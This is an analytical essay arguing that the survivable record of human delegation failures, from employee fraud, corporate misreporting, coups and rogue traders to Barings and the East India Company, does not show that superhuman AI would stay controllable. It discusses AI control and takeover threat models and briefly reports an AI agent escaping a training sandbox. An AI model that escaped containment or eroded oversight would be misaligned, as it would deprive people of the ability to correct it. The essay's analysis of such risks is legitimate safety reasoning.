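# Survivable failures of human delegation and unrecoverable failures of superhuman AI

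## The argument and its premises

Delegation means letting another party act on one's behalf with some freedom of choice. Patients delegate to surgeons, pension funds to traders, and elected governments to generals, often knowing less about the job than the party they delegate to. This usually goes well, but sometimes a trader gambles the fund away or a general seizes power, and economists and lawyers have long studied why. Several companies now hope to build superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the people and institutions meant to oversee it at most tasks that bring power. Optimists and pessimists about whether anyone could stay in charge of such a system both cite what happens when humans delegate to each other.

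Pessimists argue that there is no precedent for less capable agents staying in charge of more capable ones indefinitely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety for more than a decade, makes this case in the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, allows one exception. He told a conference in Las Vegas that the only model we have of this is a mother whose baby controls her (Fortune, 2025).

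Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the same technology, thinks the precedents are common. In dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), a transcript from an AI summit in India, he predicts that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines, and adds that academics and politicians already work with staff who are smarter than they are. LeCun had made a related case while leading AI research at Meta. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he held that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, that the urge to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, and that engineers will build AI without it. His claim about engineers is a forecast about design, but his claim about staff appeals to experience and has force. Owners, voters and ministers control experts every day, so it is wrong to say that the less capable never control the more capable.

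There is a reply to LeCun that grants all of his examples. It asks what happens when the staff turn on the boss.

### A shop owner and a bookkeeper

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law and economics. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American summary of agency law, under which an agency relationship exists once two people agree that one, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, under the principal's control. Economists use the terms more loosely, for almost any case in which one party relies on another to do something.

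A shop owner (the principal) hires a bookkeeper (the agent) because the owner has no time for the ledgers and could not read them as well. The bookkeeper therefore knows things about the shop's money that the owner does not. The bookkeeper also has discretion, for instance over which bills to pay first, and has private interests that differ from the shop's. Kolt says these three sources of trouble (unequal information, discretionary authority and doubtful loyalty) carry over to AI agents.

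A failure of delegation occurs when an agent uses entrusted power against the principal's interest, as when a bookkeeper invents a supplier and pays its invoices into a private account. Theft, concealment, reckless risk-taking with someone else's money, and seizure of control all count. An honest arithmetic error is not a failure of this kind, even though it may cost just as much.

The aftermath of the theft matters more to the argument than the theft itself. A bank statement doesn't match the ledger. The owner dismisses the bookkeeper, calls the police, recovers some of the money, hires somebody else and starts countersigning large payments. The shop is poorer but still open, and the next bookkeeper will find it harder to steal. The owner can do all this because the bookkeeper, however good with figures, has no power over the bank, the police or the lock on the office door.

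Many such stories together form a control record, the history of how often agents of some kind stayed within bounds and what harm resulted when they did not. LeCun's examples of professors and politicians rely on the control record of human staff.

### Four premises

The reply to LeCun runs as follows.

1. Human delegation fails regularly.
2. The failures are tolerable because society survives them and corrects them.
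3. Some failure of superhuman AI could be unrecoverable, in the sense that those who lost control could never regain it.
4. A record built from recoverable failures does not show that an unrecoverable one is improbable.

Therefore the human control record does not by itself reassure anyone about superhuman AI.

A little probability makes the structure plainer. Write F for the event that an agent fails its principal, and U for the event that it does so in a way nobody can recover from. Then

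P(U) = P(F) × P(U | F),

where P(U | F) is the probability that a failure, given that one occurs, is unrecoverable. If agents almost never failed, P(F) would be close to zero, P(U) could not be larger, and the rest of the argument would hardly matter. But human agents do fail, so the comfort in the human record has to come from P(U | F), which for society as a whole has so far looked like zero. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that one agent in fifty fails its principal. If society recovers every time, the product is zero. If one failure in a hundred is beyond repair, the product is one in five thousand per agent, which is not a comfortable figure for an economy that runs on millions of them.

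The claim that human delegation fails regularly is meant to rule out the easy answer that agents are nearly always loyal. It requires only that failure be a normal part of delegation, even if an infrequent one, that persists despite good wages, audits and courts. The counts of frauds and coups support this.

The claim that society tolerates these failures needs more support, because they can be disastrous for the people directly affected. A fraud can close the shop, and a coup can wreck a country for a generation. The wider society survives partly because somebody outside the failure still has the means to put things right. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that delegation to central banks, courts and regulators works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the power back. If this is correct,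 the good human record depends on such conditions, and one can ask whether they would also hold for a different kind of agent.

The premise about superhuman AI is only that an unrecoverable failure could happen, not that it is likely. But it must be more than logically possible, or the same argument would count against hiring a new bookkeeper. There has to be a credible route by which the people who lose control also lose the means of correction. Rost describes one in which the gap in ability is so large that the agent understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent. Checks that used to work independently then start to weaken together, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. Rost's analysis is conceptual and concerns a hypothetical AI with governing authority, so it makes the route intelligible without showing how probable it is. LeCun would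 object that a machine without the urge to dominate has no reason to take this route. The economist Robin Hanson would also object, because he doubts that more intelligence in an agent makes delegation go worse at all.

The argument depends most on its remaining premise, which is about evidence. An owner who has employed thirty bookkeepers and caught three of them stealing has learned something about theft, but almost nothing about the chance that a bookkeeper would take over the town, since none of the thirty was in a position to try. A record is evidence about the things its agents had the power to do, so the premise requires that human agents have mostly lacked the power to cause an unrecoverable failure. A critic should challenge this claim. Some humans, such as the officers in charge of nuclear weapons, have had terrible powers, and their restraint is some evidence. A critic might also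 say that whatever keeps human failures small, such as rivals, witnesses and courts, would keep AI failures small as well. If so, the record would be some evidence about unrecoverable failures even though it contains none.

The words "by itself" make the conclusion modest. It removes one reason for confidence and leaves the others in place, but it doesn't imply that AI will fail, or even that it probably will. Somebody could accept all four premises and still expect things to go well, for example because of tests on the AI systems themselves or firm limits on what people allow them to do.

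### An early statement, and a stronger conclusion

The contrast between breaches a society can recover from and one it cannot is at least ten years old. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) bases it on a list of AI failures that starts in 1959. The list includes a warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983, the trading software behind the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, a factory robot that killed a man in 2015, and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. Some of these failures were grave, but society recovered from all of them.

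Yampolskiy and Spellchecker consider such failures about as serious as breaches of computer security. Somebody loses money or privacy, or occasionally a life, but the defenders get another chance, and they count it as success if fewer attacks get through this year than last. The two argue that no failure of a superintelligent system is acceptable, because a single one may leave nobody able to recover and learn from it. They add that security failures are usually partial, such as a leak of a small part of the data, whereas a superintelligence is either under control or not.

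They use human beings as a test case, suggesting that if we want to know whether we can make a general intelligence safe, we should look at our attempts to make a person safe. We have tried law, religion, education, punishment and oaths for thousands of years, and people still lie, steal and kill, "usually in proportion to how much they can get away with". The best we can hope for is to reduce these tendencies to a level that society can survive. That is nearly a statement of the first two premises. The remark about getting away with things also hints at why the human record might not transfer to AI, since that record comes from people who could usually get away with little.

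They then go beyond the four premises with what they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security, which holds that every security system eventually fails. If one failure is also final, disaster is only a matter of time. But the "theorem" is a generalisation from a long list of picked locks, bribed policemen and forged signatures, and the list doesn't include how long each system lasted. Without a failure rate, "eventually" could mean next year or in a million years. They also assume that any failure is final. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. People noticed that failure and responded to it. A much more capable system might not give them the chance, but that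 claim needs a separate argument.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists into separate premises and shows the additional ones that Yampolskiy's conclusion requires. These include "No second chance, unlike cybersecurity" and the claim that permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever without bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. The argument about the human record does not need the second premise.

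Yampolskiy's position has since hardened. In an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification on 1 September 2026, he compared controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He said it would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes and whoever tampers with it. When the host raised his widely quoted figure of 99 percent for human extinction, Yampolskiy said that it stands for this impossibility rather than a measured risk. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but would still allow narrow tools for particular problems. In 2016, he and Spellchecker wrote that they could see no conceivable way to make such a ban work.

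In the same interview, he said that nobody has ever produced a safe human, since an employee may steal data and a spouse may cheat. But humans have roughly equal power, he argued, so a group of them can control any one. He expects that they could not control a machine far more intelligent than all of them. This argument is better than the perpetual motion comparison because it explains why human failures have been survivable and gives a reason to think that this safeguard would be missing with such a machine.

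### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies are now arguing publicly about delegation to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended human agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will to AI, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios, which had published the report,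 stood by it.

The other camp, according to Mills, also uses the example of cars, arguing that once statistics show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. This is a good argument from a control record, because crashes are numerous, each does limited harm, and engineers can learn from them. But it supports handing over driving far more than it supports handing over a power that nobody could take back. Amodei draws roughly the same line, between tasks and government, but his reason is legitimacy, not the risk of an irreversible mistake. Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They did not say where the first limit should lie or, as Constantin points out, who would check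 compliance.

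## How often human delegation fails and what it costs

To estimate P(F), the probability that an agent fails its principal, researchers need to know how many agents failed and how many had the chance to. Both are hard to count because agents who cheat try to hide it, and no one keeps a record of those who could have cheated but didn't. Researchers who study employees, company managers, soldiers and traders have found ways around these problems, but none of these methods solves them completely.

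### Employees

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys fraud investigators every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means using one's job to get rich by deliberately misusing the employer's money or property. Billing schemes, such as a bookkeeper inventing a supplier and paying its invoices, occurred in 21 percent of the cases and had a median loss of $90,000.

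Across all the cases, the median loss was $104,000 and the median fraud ran for twelve months before anyone detected it, down from $150,000 and eighteen months in 2016. The median loss rose with duration, from $40,000 for the third of frauds detected within six months to $1,115,000 for the 5 percent that lasted more than five years. It also rose with rank, from $50,000 when the culprit was an ordinary employee to $475,000 when it was an owner or executive. Executives took money more than three times as fast, and for nearly three times as long.

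Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audits did. More than half of the tips came from fellow employees, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Dishonest agents are therefore most often caught because someone else notices something odd and reports it. In Asia-Pacific, Latin America, the Middle East and Eastern Europe, between 85 and 89 percent of the victims had outside auditors checking their accounts, but the frauds still happened. This supports the claim that failure persists despite audits, although we can't tell from these cases how many other frauds the auditors deterred.

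The shop owner in the earlier example got some of the money back. More than half of the victims in the survey recovered nothing, and only 15 percent recovered everything.

In the ACFE survey, each examiner describes only the largest case they investigated in the period. Since 59 percent of them had handled more than five cases in two years, and 29 percent more than twenty, the survey leaves out many smaller thefts, and the median loss for all occupational fraud is probably well below $104,000. The survey also omits undetected frauds and doesn't count honest employees, so it can be used to describe detected frauds but not to estimate what fraction of bookkeepers steal.

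The only overall figure, that organisations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year, is the opinion of the fraud examiners who answered ACFE's survey. They see fraud every working day and have little reason to visit companies without it, so they may overestimate how common it is. ACFE applies the 5 percent to the whole world's output, about $111 trillion, and arrives at more than $5.5 trillion a year, some 1,600 times the losses in the cases it collected. An earlier edition, ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018), was more open about the weakness of this calculation and headed it "Projecting Total Fraud Losses Based on Imperfect Data". The examiners may be right, but an argument about how often agents fail shouldn't rely on their guess.

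### Company managers

Shareholders delegate the running of a company to managers, who know far more about it than they do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate how often large American companies deceive their investors, including the cases that nobody ever finds out about. Since no one can count undetected frauds directly, they start from an identity:

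Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught | fraud).

The numerator is the share of companies that commit a fraud which later comes to light. That share is public knowledge, so they only needed to find the denominator, the chance that a fraud gets caught.

Arthur Andersen was one of the five big auditing firms, and in 2001 it audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Late that year one of its clients, the energy company Enron, became the centre of a huge accounting scandal. Andersen did not survive the scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to examine these companies closely, as did journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls). Because nobody had seen the collapse coming, managers had no chance to clean up their accounts beforehand.

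Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They looked for frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients were as honest as the other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, then the rate of exposed fraud among Andersen's clients is the true rate of fraud. Among the other companies, the rate of exposed fraud is the true rate multiplied by the normal chance of getting caught. Dividing the other companies' rate by the Andersen clients' rate therefore gives the normal chance of getting caught.

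The detection rate depends on the kind of misconduct. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud overall and 0.52 for cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued. Their best estimate is 0.33, which pools the two kinds of misconduct that a new auditor is most likely to find. On that estimate, two in three frauds go undetected.

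In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were engaged in a securities fraud that later came to light. Dyck and colleagues divided this figure by 0.33, their estimate of the share of frauds that come to light, to estimate that roughly 10 percent of large companies were engaged in fraud, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 14 percent. Forty-one percent misreported their accounts in some way that went beyond clerical error, but Dyck and colleagues warn against treating all of these cases as serious.

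The 10 percent estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies and that scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. The first assumption holds up well. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients did not look more fraudulent than other companies. In 2004 to 2006, after the panic had passed, there was no longer a statistically significant gap in how often the two groups got caught. The second assumption is surely false, but if some of the clients' frauds stayed hidden, the true rate of fraud is even higher, which is why Dyck and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

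I would be less confident about the choice of 0.33.

The estimate relies on misconduct that auditors can spot, and the comparison included only 21 frauds that auditors exposed. Using the ratio for securities fraud, 0.47, lowers the yearly rate to about 7 percent. An earlier draft with the same title, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put the rate at one large company in seven, with only a quarter of frauds detected.

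The main measure of fraud counts shareholder lawsuits that companies settled, usually without a court deciding whether the managers meant to deceive. Some of these cases may therefore not involve an agent turning on its principal. A fraud also counts in every year it lasts, so fewer companies start one in a given year than are committing one.

Dyck and colleagues take two cost estimates from earlier research. A company loses about 25 percent of its share value when a fraud comes to light. An undetected fraud costs about 11 percent, judging by how far the shares of companies with suspicious accounts lagged behind others over a year. Since a third of frauds come to light, the average fraud costs close to 16 percent of a company's value. With a tenth of companies involved, the yearly cost is 1.6 percent of the value of all listed shares, or $254 billion in 2004. Their figure of $830 billion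 for 2021 applies the old rate to that year's much higher share prices, so it doesn't show whether managers had become more honest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened auditing rules in 2002, but the data end too early to show its effect. The estimates also leave out losses to lenders, suppliers, and employees who lost their jobs or pensions.

### Soldiers

Governments entrust their officers with weapons and troops, and sometimes the officers use them to try to remove the government. Powell and Thyne (2011) list such attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

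By that definition there were 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them, almost exactly half, succeeded. More than two thirds took place in Africa and the Americas. The number of countries grew a great deal over the period, but if it averaged about 150, a country had on average one attempt every twenty years and one successful coup every forty. Few countries were close to these rates, since some had many coups and others had none.

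Coups have become rarer but have not stopped. Transcend (2016), a news site, reported a total of about 475 attempts by July 2016, using the same dataset. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives 245 successful coups by 2024, 18 more than by 2010. That is a little more than one a year, compared with nearly four a year up to 2010. Officers took power in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, and Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. They also announced that coming updates would revise the data substantially, so all these totals may change.

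The success rate of coups depends heavily on whether conspiracies count as failures. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival dataset from the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Coups succeeded in 54 percent of actual attempts, but the share falls to 41 percent if conspiracies count as failures. Even experts can struggle to tell these categories apart. The Cline Center withdrew one version of its data because it had classified the events in Guinea-Bissau as only a conspiracy.

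Most coups are failures of delegation in a fairly literal sense. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led the majority of coups from 1950 to 2020, and that high-ranking officers, whom governments had put in command, were the largest group. An officer who overthrows a dictator fails the dictator, though perhaps not the public.

Powell and Thyne's definition also leaves out presidents who cancel elections and stay in office, a failure that matters a good deal to voters. Such a president has turned on the people who delegated power to him, but he isn't counted because he is the sitting executive and has not unseated one. A count of coups also doesn't measure the harm they do. A junta that lasted eight days and one that ruled for twenty years each add one to the total.

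### Traders

A rogue trader makes unauthorised bets and hides them from their employer. There is no good estimate of how many traders do this, but banks and regulators have described the worst cases in detail, and their accounts show how a small failure grows.

Jérôme Kerviel worked for the French bank Société Générale. According to *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, he began hiding positions of up to €15 million in 2005, and by 2006 they had reached €135 million. His manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the post empty for more than two months. By the end of March, Kerviel had built up a position of €5.5 billion. In January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise in share prices, although the limit for his entire desk was €125 million.

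He hid all this by entering fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones, then deleting them before anyone had to confirm them. The inspectors found 947 such trades. When colleagues asked questions, he made up answers and sometimes forged emails to support them. He doesn't seem to have stolen anything, though larger official profits would have raised his bonus.

After the Kerviel scandal, the Swiss bank UBS checked whether the same thing could happen there. Its July 2008 review found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit systematically over a long period, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), a ruling by Britain's financial regulator at the time. Three years later Kweku Adoboli, a trader in the bank's London branch, was hiding his losses with fictitious trades much like Kerviel's. His desk had earned $9 million in all of 2010 and was earning $52 million by the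 second quarter of 2011, but his managers did not ask how. When the desk exceeded its risk limit that summer, a supervisor congratulated its traders on the day's profit and reminded them to ask permission next time.

Yasuo Hamanaka, the head of copper trading at the Japanese trading company Sumitomo, recorded his speculative trades in private notebooks and forged his superiors' signatures. *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, an order by the US futures regulator, the CFTC, describes how he and an American firm bought up copper to force the price higher. At times in late 1995 they controlled all the copper in the London Metal Exchange's warehouses. The price later fell from about $2,800 a tonne to less than $2,000, so copper buyers around the world had been paying inflated prices because of the scheme. Sumitomo maintained that Hamanaka had acted without its knowledge. The CFTC made no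 finding on this but noted that company officials had overlooked several warnings.

Toshihide Iguchi, a bond dealer at the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa, lost $200,000 in 1984 and kept trading to try to win it back. He lost an average of $400,000 per working day for eleven years, until he confessed, according to GlobalCapital's *Old Money*. FDIC (1995), testimony from the agency that insures American bank deposits, describes how senior managers then deliberately tried to deceive regulators about the losses. The US government expelled the bank, which sold its American branches and most of its loans there for $3.37 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Pleads Guilty, Pays Record Fine to Settle Fraud Case*. Earlier in 1995, Nick Leeson had destroyed Barings, which Time's *Rogues Gallery* calls Britain's oldest merchant bank.

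| Firm and trader | Year of discovery | Loss | Time undetected | Fate of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale (Kerviel) | 2008 | €4.9 billion | About two and a half years | Survived |
| Sumitomo (Hamanaka) | 1996 | $2.6 billion | About ten years | Survived |
| UBS (Adoboli) | 2011 | $2.3 billion | At least three months | Survived, with a £29.7 million fine |
| Barings (Leeson) | 1995 | Nearly $1.3 billion | About two and a half years | Collapsed |
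| Daiwa (Iguchi) | 1995 | $1.1 billion | About eleven years | Survived, but had to leave the US |

Such lists are biased because they include only traders who lost money. At the end of 2007 Kerviel's hidden bets were €1.5 billion in profit, and he was concealing that too. If he had closed his positions then, he might never have been listed. Other traders presumably did stop in time. So unauthorised trading must be more common than the famous cases suggest, and the typical episode must be much less costly.

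### Many small failures and a few huge ones

There is good evidence that delegation fails regularly, though no one has a single rate for it. Roughly a tenth of large American companies were deceiving their investors in a typical year around 2000, and governments faced a coup attempt about once every twenty years. Employee theft is common enough to support a worldwide profession of fraud examiners.

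However, the frequency of failures is a poor guide to their cost. In the cases that ACFE collected, the average loss was $1,457,000, fourteen times the median, and three quarters of the victims lost $600,000 or less, which is less than half the average. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare cases make up much of the total, so a run of past losses is an unreliable basis for predicting future ones.

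By a rough calculation, the costliest quarter of cases accounts for at least 87 percent of the money lost. A quarter of the cases cost no more than $22,000 each, the next quarter no more than $104,000, and the third no more than $600,000. In a group of a hundred such cases, the seventy-five smallest losses would therefore total at most about $18 million, while all hundred, at the average loss, would total about $146 million. The true share of the costliest quarter is higher still, because ACFE caps the largest 2.5 percent of losses before it calculates the average.

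Rogue traders' losses are even more extreme. Hamanaka lost $2.6 billion, as much as 25,000 frauds of median size. Kerviel lost more in a few days of January 2008 than the $3.4 billion total (after capping) that ACFE reports for its 2,402 cases.

Judging delegation by how often it fails can therefore be misleading. If employers had prevented the half of the frauds in the survey that caused the smallest losses, the number of failures would have fallen by 50 percent, but total losses would have fallen by about 2 percent at most.

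## Why society survives these failures, and where it might not

Even the costliest of these failures had limits. Hamanaka never controlled the copper mines, and after his scheme collapsed, manufacturers went on making pipes and wire. In almost every fraud and coup on record, some people suffered badly but the society around them carried on. This is reassuring about a new kind of agent only if the reasons society survived still apply.

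### What makes a failure survivable

The most basic reason society survives these failures is that an agent usually controls only part of society's resources. Other people can use the rest to repair the damage, as the mine owners did when they kept digging.

Agents also mostly fail separately. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, murdered more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998, but tens of thousands of other doctors continued to care for their patients. Recovery is much harder when many agents fail at once. Bankers did so before the 2008 financial crisis, and governments had to step in with public money.

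People also have to discover the failure. Shipman's crimes came to light after one victim's daughter, who was a solicitor, realised that her mother's will was forged. An outsider must then be able to stop and punish the agent. The police could do that to a doctor, but it is harder when the agent runs the government. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations about the Watergate burglary. He obeyed, and resigned sixteen days after the ruling because Congress was about to remove him. The court had no troops to enforce its order, but Nixon would have needed a lot of help to defy it.

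People must also be able to replace the agent. When General Douglas MacArthur publicly opposed President Truman's policy in the Korean War, Truman dismissed him and gave the command to General Matthew Ridgway. Finally, people can improve the rules afterwards, as Congress did when it tightened American auditing law within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy.

Society can manage without some of these conditions for a long time. Nobody stopped Shipman for twenty-three years, but he never controlled enough to do damage on a national scale. A limit on what the agent controls gives everyone else time to notice and respond.

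A society can survive a failure that some of its people or institutions do not. Shipman murdered many of his patients, but British society survived. The collapse of Barings is a good case for studying this difference because it destroyed a bank but not the banking system.

### Barings

In 1992 Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, sent the 25-year-old Nick Leeson to run its new futures business in Singapore. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Leeson's job was to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying a contract on the cheaper exchange and selling the same contract on the other. His managers thought this was nearly riskless because the two trades offset each other.

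According to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, Leeson opened a secret account, number 88888, on 3 July 1992, almost as soon as the business started trading on the Singapore exchange. He used it to hide losses on unauthorised bets. He could do this because he ran both the trading and the back office, which records and settles trades, so he was checking his own work.

Leeson had a chance to stop in July 1993, when the market rose and turned his hidden loss of £6 million into a profit, according to *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank* (Leeson, 1996), a set of extracts from his memoir. He was using the account again the following Monday. He had four bosses in three cities, and says this let him run things his own way. As a convicted fraudster, he has reasons to blame his managers, but the official inquiry also found that nobody at Barings took responsibility for his activities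 in 1994.

Leeson's hidden losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million a year later. When the auditors came, he concealed a £50 million gap in the accounts with documents he had forged using scissors, glue and a fax machine.

Barings had plenty of warnings. In 1994 its internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Nick Leeson, but the bank didn't do it. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for 18 July 1995, managers in London believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients in Singapore against collateral of about £31 million, and did not ask why. They also did not ask how a low-risk business could be so profitable. At one point that business produced over 60 percent of the revenue of the bank's worldwide derivatives operations, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors*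 (1995).

By early 1995 Leeson was betting that Japanese share prices would rise, that bond prices would fall and that the markets would stay calm. On 17 January an earthquake struck Kobe and share prices dropped. He increased his bets, and in early February he briefly won back everything he had lost since the New Year. Then prices moved against him in all his markets. A quarter of the eventual loss came on a single day. By 27 February he had lost £827 million, which rose to £927 million once others had closed his positions. Barings had capital of about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia suggests that Barings might have survived if somebody had looked inside account 88888 at Christmas.

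The Bank of England spent the last weekend of February trying to arrange a rescue of Barings. On the Monday, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament why it had failed (Hansard, 1995). British banks had been ready to replace all the lost capital, but only if someone could cap further losses on Leeson's open contracts, and nobody would take on an unlimited liability. Barings, which had about 4,000 employees, went into administration, and its customers' deposits were frozen.

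The banking system carried on after Barings failed. In the Bank of England's *Report and accounts 1995* (1995), the governor explained that Barings was insolvent, not just short of cash, so any public money put into it would almost certainly have been lost. He also said that the danger to other banks seemed relatively small. The central bank stood ready to lend to them if he was wrong. ING, a Dutch financial group, bought Barings for £1, and 23 Barings executives resigned or lost their jobs. A Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison. The inquiry reported in under five months, and the Bank of England accepted all seventeen recommendations addressed to it.

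All the conditions were therefore present, although exposure came too late to save Barings. The weakest seems to be the improvement in rules. Bankers learned from Leeson that a trader should not control the records of his own trades, but Kerviel and Adoboli still got past the controls. Kerviel's bank, Société Générale, lost several times as much as Barings had and survived because it had far more capital.

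When Barings failed, larger institutions could also limit the damage. ING could absorb the bank, and the Bank of England could support other banks if the trouble spread. If a failure affected all of society, there would be no larger institution to step in.

### Armies

Inside a country, the agent most able to cause such a failure is usually the army. A society builds an army because it fears others, and then has reason to fear the army itself. The political scientist Peter Feaver examines this problem in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), asking how a military can be strong enough to do what civilians want and obedient enough to do only that. Democracies make the problem harder by putting amateurs in charge. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver's summary of democratic theory: "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in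 charge". LeCun's point about politicians and their staff therefore also applies when the staff are armed.

Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, treats the civilian executive as a principal and the military as its agent. In his account, whether officers obey depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. The Ashbrook Center's review of the book, *Civilian Rumsfeld*, explains that the agent is either "working" or "shirking". Shirking covers much more than coups, and includes a general being deliberately slow to carry out an order or leaking a plan he dislikes.

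The theory fits everyday disobedience in an established democracy well. It fits coups less well, because punishment requires force and the army has most of it. An unarmed minister can punish a general only if other soldiers carry out the punishment.

Armies usually obey their civilian governments. On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and some 200 civil guards stormed the Spanish parliament and held its members at gunpoint, while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos phoned the regional commanders, then appeared on television in uniform to order the army to stay loyal. Most garrisons stayed in their barracks, and the coup was over by the next afternoon. Tejero and the general both went to prison. The plotters had needed thousands of other officers to join them, and each had to guess what the rest would do. An army is made up of many agents, and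 civilian control depends on them not all rebelling at once.

About half of all coup attempts succeed, but countries have mostly survived even those. Argentina's generals took over in 1976, killed thousands of people, and gave up power in 1983 after losing a war and wrecking the economy. A junta still needs taxes, harvests and conscripts from the population it rules, and its members quarrel, grow old and die. These weaknesses, which don't depend on good institutions, have helped many countries recover from military rule.

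### The East India Company in Bengal

Some agents do replace their principals permanently. The English East India Company traded in Bengal by permission of the Mughal emperors, who ruled much of India, and of the nawabs who governed Bengal in their name. In 1717 an emperor exempted the Company's goods from customs duty in return for a small annual payment. The Company's employees soon used the exemption to avoid duty on their private trade, which cost the nawabs revenue.

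In 1757 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah fought the Company's troops at Plassey. His own general, Mir Jafar, had made a secret deal with the Company and kept his men out of the battle. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab, removed him three years later and then put him back. In 1765, after another defeat, the emperor Shah Alam II appointed the Company his *diwan*, the official who collected the taxes of Bengal. In exchange, the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year.

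The Company spent the taxes on its army and on goods to sell abroad. Within a decade it had stopped paying the emperor, cut the nawab's allowance and taken over the administration. The emperor knew what was going on, but he couldn't dismiss the Company as his tax collector because it now had the revenue and the soldiers. His dynasty never recovered, and the British exiled the last emperor in 1858.

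Delegation and conquest each made the other easier. The grant of 1765 was largely conquest, since Shah Alam was bargaining with an army that had just beaten him. But the Company had gained its foothold through decades of permissions, and it won at Plassey because a general betrayed his ruler.

The East India Company escaped the Mughal emperor's control because it had ships, credit and trained troops that he could not reach, and its survival did not depend on him. Greater intelligence had little to do with it. The British state had more force than the Company and remained able to control it. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773 and took away its Indian territories in 1858. The people of Bengal, who had no say in any of this, suffered a famine in 1770 that killed millions and remained under British rule until 1947. Britain was able to correct the failure, but it was permanent for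 the emperor and lasted nearly two centuries for his subjects.

### Nuclear command

A large nuclear war, which has not yet happened, is the clearest exception to the claim that society survives its agents' failures. A few officers and political leaders control weapons that could kill much of humanity. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) note in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cut food production for years, and might lead to the collapse of civilisation or even human extinction. Nobody knows how likely those outcomes would be, but a society cannot count on recovering from them.

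Governments want nuclear weapons to be available whenever a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, but never to be used by accident or without authority. Feaver named the conflict between these aims the always-never dilemma. A coded lock helps prevent unauthorised use, but it may also leave a crew unable to fire if its leaders are dead. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add the demand for close civilian control, which can make both problems worse.

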